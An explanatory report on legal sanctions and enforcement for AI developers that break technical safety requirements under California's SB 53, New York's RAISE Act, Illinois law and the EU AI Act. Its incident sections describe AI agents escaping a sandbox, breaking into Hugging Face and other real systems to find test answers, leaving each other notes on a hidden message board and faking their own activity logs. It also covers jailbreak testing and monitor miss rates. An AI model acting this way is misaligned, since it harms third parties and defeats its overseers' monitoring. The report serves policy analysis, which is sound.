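# Legal sanctions on AI developers that violate technical safety requirements

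## What the requirements and the sanctions are

Technical safety requirements are legal duties about how a company tests, secures, documents, limits or monitors an advanced AI model. Sanctions are the fines, orders and trade restrictions that governments impose on developers for breaking these duties or, in some cases, after an official finding that a model is dangerous.

Most of this law is new. The large AI companies first wrote safety plans voluntarily, and lawmakers built on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, opens with a finding that such plans were already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of a similar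 law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and to have a safety plan and a yearly audit from 2028. In the European Union, the AI Act has bound the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

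### Whom the rules cover

A developer is the company that trains an AI model, or has one trained, and offers it under its own name. EU law calls this company a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a company based outside the EU is also a provider once it makes a model available on the EU market, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an app. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the three state laws just as broadly. It says they cover any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, which in practice means every major developer.

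A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks. Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition, which requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Both are hard to measure, so lawmakers and regulators instead use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. They count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

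Three thresholds of training compute are now in use. Above 10²³ operations, the European Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under the Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and classed as having systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties of testing, security and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and call a model above it a frontier model. They reserve the heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

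The count includes all the compute used to train a model, including later stages. If a company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on later reinforcement learning (training by reward), neither stage alone crosses California's threshold, but the combined total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does. The EU is more lenient with companies that adapt someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes a provider itself only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

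Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. According to Lawfare, the 10²⁶ threshold reflects scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but ambiguities in the state definitions could cause years of uncertainty if officials leave them to the courts. The EU can correct mistakes in individual cases. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold as the technology changes. California has no such mechanism, so a model that reaches frontier ability with less compute stays outside SB 53 until the legislature rewrites the definition. The state's Department of Technology reviews the wording every year but can only recommend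 changes. The legislature also told the department to consider whether anyone except the developer can verify that a model is covered, which is a fair concern because the developer holds the records of its training runs. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10²⁶ at a handful, with about 30 projected by 2027.

### Four kinds of requirement

A developer's legal duties determine what an authority must later prove against it. A duty may require the developer to disclose or document information, follow a process, achieve a result, or comply with its safety framework, which is the developer's own published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks.

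Compliance with the disclosure requirements is the easiest to check. SB 53 requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An official can check most of this by reading the company's website. Violations are harder to prove when the complaint is that a published statement is false, because the falsehood must be material and the developer is not liable if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

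Article 55 of the AI Act is the clearest example of a duty of process. The text given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires a provider to evaluate such a model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour. Compliance depends on whether the company did this work properly, regardless of whether the model later causes harm. The relevant evidence is therefore which tests the company ran, when it ran them, and what counted as good testing at that time.

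The same article also contains a duty of result, which requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for the hardware and buildings that house it. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, lists what the protection should guard against, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model. It does not quantify "adequate", which depends on the circumstances and the risks. A theft therefore does not prove a violation, because a determined thief can defeat adequate protection, and a provider with no security incidents may still be in violation. An authority has to establish how secure the model was and argue how secure it should have been.

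A duty to follow one's own safety framework is different because the developer writes the rule. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, from the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous to the security of its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does). The developer must then comply with the framework or face a possible civil penalty. The attorney general has to show what the developer promised in the framework and that it did something else. A vague promise is hard to break, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to write vaguely. New York's lawmakers seem to have noticed this problem. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the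 developer "handles" it. The effect of this difference will depend on how courts interpret those words.

Lawyers at Akerman, a US firm, point out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois audit is meant to fill that gap. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the outcome. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations.

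The same event can raise different legal questions under each kind of duty. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the question in the EU would be whether the security was adequate, while in California it would be whether the company had followed the security practices in its framework. The company might not have to report the theft to California, because SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results.

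### Punishment and prevention

Some sanctions punish a past violation. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, once it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. California's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, also applies only to what a developer has already done or failed to do.

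Other measures aim to prevent harm and may not require a violation. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, even if the provider has followed every rule. The Commission can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where that is "necessary and appropriate". These measures are not necessarily milder than a fine, because withdrawal could easily cost more for a company that depends on one leading model. A provider that ignores an Article 93 request can be fined for that alone.

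SB 53 does not give the attorney general a comparable power to halt a risky model. New York and Illinois come slightly closer, because they bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a developer can meet the requirement even if its model is dangerous.

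The table sets out the main types of sanction, including those that come from export and trade law.

| Sanction | What it does | Who imposes it | Is a past violation necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The company pays a sum that the regulator sets | European Commission | Yes |
| Civil penalty | The company pays a sum to the state, without a criminal conviction | A court, when an attorney general sues | Yes |
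| Corrective order | The company must change the model or its safeguards | European Commission | No, if an evaluation raises serious concern |
| Withdrawal from the market | The company must stop offering the model | European Commission | Article 93 does not make it a condition |
| Export restriction | The company needs a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad | US Commerce Department | No |
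| Blacklisting | Others may not deal freely with a named organisation; the US Entity List, for example, bars sales of controlled goods to it without a licence | A government | No; a judgment about national security can be enough |
| Trade measure against a state | One state limits its trade with another | A state or group of states | It depends on the legal ground |

Fines and civil penalties are both payments, but they are imposed differently. The Commission decides on a fine itself, and the company can then challenge it in court. A state attorney general seeking a civil penalty has to persuade a court before the company owes anything.

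### From requirement to review

A case normally involves a requirement, a trigger, an investigation, a finding, a measure and a review, in that order. The EU has the fullest version of this process. If criminals used a model with systemic risk to carry out a serious cyberattack, the requirement would be the provider's duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate such risks. The trigger might be the provider's own incident report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the investigation, the Commission can demand documents and information and have the model evaluated. If it believes that the provider broke the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review that fine from scratch and may cancel, reduce or raise it.

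Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access to its model risks a separate fine, even if the original suspicion turns out to be wrong. In California, a judge makes the finding and orders the measure, because the attorney general can only sue.

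A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, so a complaint in December 2026 about one of these older models may fail because the deadline has not passed.

### Companies and states

A company is subject to the law of the places where it does business, which for AI safety means national, state or EU law. Countries have obligations to each other under international law. If a country breaches them, other countries cannot fine it as a regulator fines a company, but they can restrict trade with it, suspend rights it holds under a treaty, or take countermeasures. Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law but are permitted, within limits, in response to another country's breach.

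No treaty in force in December 2026 provides for sanctions on a state that breaks AI safety rules. The nearest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, followed by a three-month wait, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one ratification in October 2026, by the EU, which is not a member state. Even if four more had followed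 in December, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027.

The convention's entry into force would not create a sanction either. It would set up a Conference of the Parties to interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it, but the Conference is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The convention's subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is only loosely related to test protocols and the security of model weights. The EU declared on ratifying that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so a provider in Europe would face the same fines and orders as before.

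## How a possible violation comes to light

Authorities do not continuously monitor a developer's training runs and tests, so they rely on others to report possible violations. The law provides a different reporting channel for each kind of informant.

### What a developer must report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds. The first is a death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, and the second is a death or injury caused by the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The fourth, which doesn't require any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round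 controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES must review it and may pass it to other state bodies, but the law does not oblige anyone to investigate. The report stays out of the public records, although Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027. Every frontier developer has a duty to report, but only a large one faces a civil penalty for failing to do so.

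New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. New York's deadline for reporting one is much shorter than California's.

The EU definition of a serious incident is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, so the deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

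| Where | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU, under the Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
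| EU, under the Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU, under the Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU, under the Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved.

US federal incident reporting relies mostly on political pressure. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but the incident practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026). California's SB 53 could make such guidance enforceable. Cal OES may designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that chooses to follow that standard then violates California law if it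 fails to meet it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without human direction, and some of their safeguards were off. They ran in a sandbox, a test environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

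Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. KQED reported that the company shut it down on its own. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It also notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI.

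OpenAI disclosed the connection about a day after making it, but the longer delay came earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The company conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board.

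California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, but SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts. If the events of late May had been reportable and one team's observation counted as discovery, the deadline would have passed before mid-June. If discovery requires the people in charge to understand what happened, a company whose teams communicate badly gets more time to report.

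### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

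The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One concluded that its target was real and continued anyway. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

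Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic and Irregular had also missed them for up to three months, so the break-ins might well have stayed unknown without the review.

### Was any of this reportable?

The Hugging Face break-in apparently did not have to be reported in California. Arnold and Llerena argued in July that it fell outside the three categories that require harm and that it was doubtful under the fourth. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available, because nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide their work. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, since the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A Cal OES official said at a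 legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Sixteen days later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, published an independent review. Mission Local reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception of the developer. This evidence might not have changed the official answer, because the element of catastrophic risk would still have been in dispute. Still, it is awkward that the evidence appeared after the state had given its view. Under the rule, a developer must know, before it reports, the sort of facts that a report is supposed to help officials find out.

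The EU's five-day reporting category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the case better because it does not depend on injury or proof of deception. But GovAI points out that even in this category, the rules do not require an independent outside investigation after a report arrives.

### Insiders and business customers

Employees can know about a problem long before their company reports it, as the team at OpenAI did in May. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law does not prescribe a form for the disclosure. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal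 channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it, and brief its officers and directors every quarter. The attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports reviewed but does not have to open a case.

This may not have helped in May. An engineer who saw agents swapping notes would have had to link the notes to a catastrophic risk or a violation, and the state later judged that there was no reportable incident even in July. The definition also leaves out contractors and former employees. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel recommended adding both in November 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

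The EU's whistleblower tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including contractors, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A whistleblower can write in any official EU language through a secure inbox, then follow the report's progress and answer questions from the AI Office without giving a name. The office has committed to protecting the whistleblower's identity, but it remains free to decide whether to investigate.

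Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model, a separate right to complain. A complainant must explain why it qualifies, make a reasoned case that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, and attach evidence where it can. It signs the form and emails it to the AI Office, so it cannot stay anonymous, and a small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. The article sets no deadline for a decision. This route should work well for failures that downstream providers can see, such as missing technical documentation, but they are unlikely to know what happened in the model provider's test environment.

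### Everyone else

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES through the same portal as developers. The office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. In the EU, the general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a campaign group has no formal channel of its own for a complaint against a model provider.

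Watchdogs tend to publish their allegations. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had just made binding, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, and state officials would neither confirm nor deny that they were investigating. Such allegations are strongest when they compare two public documents, the developer's safety framework and its safety report for the new model, and much weaker when they concern what happened inside the company. Journalists sometimes uncover more. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had taken over a German website.

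Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must identify the provider's contact point and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, starting with a request for information, but it does not have to.

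Rivals and intelligence services have no comparable procedure, and no rule governs what their claims must contain or how an authority must respond. A claim can still have large effects, as the report of a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) did before the US export-control order of June 2026. Officials have good reason to be careful with these claims, since a rival gains from the accusation and an intelligence service may refuse to show how it knows.

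### The developer that looks hardest

Six of the runs Anthropic reviewed were bad, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing a bad one. Finding such events takes a deliberate search of nearly all the runs, which the developer has to pay for.

The search also tends to make the developer look worse. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. A wider review later found unexpected activity on websites of two US government agencies, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers quickly found incidents of their own once they had a reason to check. If one company reads all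 its logs and reports three incidents while a second reads none and reports nothing, the first appears more dangerous. The second has also complied with SB 53, because the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident.

The summer's disclosures are evidence against the most cynical view, since both companies published far more than California required. OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. That explanation fits Anthropic less well, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. But OpenAI still received a subpoena and then, on 16 November, a lawsuit from California, which may make other companies' lawyers more wary of disclosure.

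SB 53 penalizes developers that fail to report an incident, but the penalty doesn't cover incidents below the reporting threshold. Newsom's panel proposed widening the range of reportable incidents and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The wider range would matter more than the shorter deadline, which would have made little difference in July, when both companies disclosed within a week of discovery.

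A duty to monitor models would address the underlying problem more directly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI itself wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Under such a rule, failing to read the logs would itself be a violation.

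Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and pool some reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. This would give officials a better picture of the risks, but an authority cannot open a case against a developer it cannot identify. Reducing the penalty for prompt disclosure would avoid that difficulty, but SB 53 bases the penalty only on the severity of the violation.

Audits reduce reliance on the developer's own account if the auditor can see enough. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. Both groups also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California passed two laws in 2026 to register auditors and set standards for them, but neither requires a developer to hire one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's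 *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Illinois audit will be mandatory, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor. A METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials might assign the auditors instead.

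## Showing by tests and records that a technical requirement was broken

An incident report or a complaint gives an authority a reason to open a case, but the authority still has to show that the developer broke a rule. It can prove some violations in an afternoon by showing that a required document is missing. Others require lengthy testing on the developer's own computers, and a few depend on what a sentence means, which testing can't settle.

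### Evidence for each kind of duty

When a developer must disclose something, the missing disclosure is itself the evidence of a violation. If a developer releases a new frontier model in California without a transparency report, an official can prove the violation with little more than the release announcement and a dated copy of the company's website. To prove that a published statement is false, the official needs an internal record that contradicts it.

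A provider that has met a duty of process, such as a duty to test its model, should be able to produce logs of the prompts, the model's answers, the dates and the exact version tested. Companies now create more of these records than they used to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. If the review for a released model were missing, or dated after the release, a regulator could prove without testing the model itself that the company had skipped a step.

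An authority needs different records to show that a developer broke a security duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people, detailed access logs, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and outside audits. An authority can use records of these measures to work out who accessed the weights, what problems the last penetration test found and whether anyone fixed them.

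The victim of a break-in may hold useful records too. When the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August about the Hugging Face intrusion, they cited Hugging Face's own technical report, which put the agent's actions at more than 17,000. A figure from the victim is harder for OpenAI to dismiss than a regulator's guess. But a victim's logs show only what happened on its own systems, so evidence about the state of OpenAI's safeguards has to come from OpenAI.

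A breach of the developer's safety framework is easiest to prove when the framework contains a number or a date, but many promises have neither. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises to run models in sandboxes with outward network access restricted "by default". Network logs can show that an agent reached the internet, but not whether the failure of a default restriction breaks that promise.

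### What access the EU can demand

In May 2026 the European Commission still depended on AI developers to offer it access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had set off that spring's debate about AI and cybersecurity, but had not been given access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

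Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the AI Act. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) explains that the Commission may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details. The table lists the kinds of access in Article 2 of that regulation, with an example of what an evaluator could learn from each.

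| Access | What an evaluator could learn |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to the model | How the model answers, including how often harmful requests succeed |
| Model weights | What the model can do once someone has trained the refusals out of it |
| Source code | Whether filters and monitors work as the provider described them |
| Hosting infrastructure | Who can reach the weights, and how easily |
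| The system's state during use | What happens inside the system while the model produces an answer |
| Internal access, up to everything that employees have | How unreleased versions behave, and which safeguards apply to staff |

API access is enough for the simplest tests of a model's behaviour. Testers with only this access can learn almost nothing about the security of the building that houses the model, and they can underestimate the model's abilities, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it.

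The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and it may set a minimum speed and capacity. Without such a minimum, a provider could make a test of several thousand long tasks impossible by slowing the connection. More generally, the provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the regulator's questions and adjust the model to them before the next round. With logging off, the evaluators may have the only records of the tests, so any finding will depend on how well they kept them.

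Under Article 3, the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract during at least the previous 12 months. Article 4 lets it recruit experts through an open call or public procurement, or appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly. The pool of suitable experts may be small. Irregular and Apollo Research, two firms with experience of testing frontier models, both evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, according to the company's safety report for the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Such work doesn't automatically disqualify an expert under the regulation, but a provider under investigation would surely bring it up.

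### Industry's security objections

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected in April 2026 to the draft of these rules. It called the access unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to prefer APIs and use deeper access only as a last resort, and said that access equal to employees' would create "a dangerous precedent". It also argued that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 to keep the model secure, since companies use access logs to detect intruders.

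The argument about logs is the strongest of these, because security teams try to stop outsiders from reaching a leading model's weights without leaving a trace in the developer's logs. CCIA Europe suggested controlled evaluation environments, which would keep the logs but protect the regulator's questions. The final regulation keeps the power to gain unlogged access but limits it to what the evaluation needs. It does not say who must watch for intruders while access is unlogged.

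The association had more success with its objections about the appointment of experts. It complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an appointment, and the final text lets them submit reasoned observations. An expert must commit to confidentiality and to suitable security protocols throughout the appointment, and the European Commission must assess those protocols beforehand. The Commission may end the appointment if the expert fails to protect business secrets or if there are serious doubts about the expert's independence. Providers may also get a chance to propose safer methods for sharing live data.

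The Commission barely narrowed the access that evaluators can be given. The final text requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but it still lists the weights, the source code and the level of access that employees have. The industry also asked for a duty to delete data when an expert's contract ends and a ban on one expert evaluating competing providers. Articles 2 to 4 contain neither. The Commission seems to have had the better argument on breadth, because an evaluator with only API access could not check compliance with a duty about physical security or internal use. The evaluators' own security is a less settled question, and one leak of weights from an expert's laptop would do lasting damage to the arrangement.

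### Nine successes in 500 tries

Suppose a rule allows at most 1% of harmful requests to succeed. A regulator sends a model 500 such requests, and nine succeed. That rate of 1.8% is nearly twice the limit and looks like a clear violation.

But a model whose true rate is exactly 1% complies with the rule and can still exceed that rate in a sample by chance. It would produce five successes in 500 tries on average. If the tries are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes is C(500, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(500 − *k*), where C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tries succeed. Adding up the chances for zero to eight successes gives 0.933, so the chance of nine or more is 0.067, or about 7%.

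If the regulator instead sends 2,000 requests and 36 succeed, the rate is again 1.8%. The compliant model would now average 20 successes, and would reach 36 or more by luck in only about one test in 1,300 (a probability of about 0.00075). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 0.8% to 3.4% for the small test and from about 1.3% to 2.5% for the large one, so only the small test's range includes the legal limit.

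The 7% is the chance of such a bad result if the model is exactly at the limit. It is not the chance that the model complies, so it does not imply a 93% chance of a violation. The regulator wants the chance that the model is over the limit given the result, and to calculate that, it also needs to know how common violations are.

If a regulator tests 1,000 models, 900 with a true success rate of exactly 1%, which complies, and 100 with a true rate of 2%, which does not, about 60 of the compliant models and 67 of the violators will fail by showing nine or more successes in 500 tries. Only 53% of the models that fail are then in violation. If half of the 1,000 models had a true rate of 2%, that figure would be 91%, although the same test would still fail 7% of compliant models. With 2,000 tries and a cut-off of 36, the original 900 compliant models would produce less than one false alarm on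 average, and the test would catch about 76 of the 100 violators. A regulator with any doubt about a small test should therefore run a bigger one, if it can afford to.

Running more tests makes it more likely that a compliant model will fail one by chance. If a model were exactly at ten different limits and a regulator ran a separate 500-try test for each, the chance of at least one result this bad would be about even. The regulator should therefore decide which tests count before it sees the results. Whether a 7% chance of a compliant model failing a single test is acceptable depends on the standard of proof, which varies between sanctions.

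The arithmetic also assumes that the 500 tries are independent. If they are ten requests in 50 wordings each, a single weakness could account for all nine successes, and the sample is effectively much smaller than 500.

### What else can undo a finding

The rule in the example does not define what counts as one try. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about ten hours developing a jailbreak for it. The jailbreak worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when the attacker could make up to 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%. The model would comply with a 1% rule that counts attempts but violate one that counts requests.

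The choice of test requests matters as much. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitor for screening the model's answers caught 88.8% of those it should have flagged. Its miss rate would probably be different in ordinary traffic, where most attempts at misuse are clumsier. Unless the rule named the test set in advance, a developer would object to a difficult set and a regulator to an easy one.

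The version tested may differ from the version at issue in the case. Outside specialists spent 3,526 hours attacking the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they used earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI changed the monitor's settings several times during the testing and later revised the policy that defined a harmful answer. It thought the newer model would probably not change the results much, and that may be right, but in a contested case the developer's lawyers would point out that the test was of a different product. A regulator can protect itself by recording the exact version tested and, where it has access to the weights, keeping a copy under seal.

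Two competent tests can also give different results. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on OpenAI's own simulated networks, where one success in 16 trials counted as a pass. When Irregular tested a near-final version on its own multi-stage scenarios, the model solved none. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model got the password from a logging service that the testers had left exposed, instead of by the intended route. The pass stood because the model found the intended weakness after the testers closed the gap. But a developer could have challenged the original result, and an expert for the other side could have defended it as realistic hacking.

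Test scores can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling dangerous abilities, treats any single measurement of an ability as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw it out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and that the company paused access.

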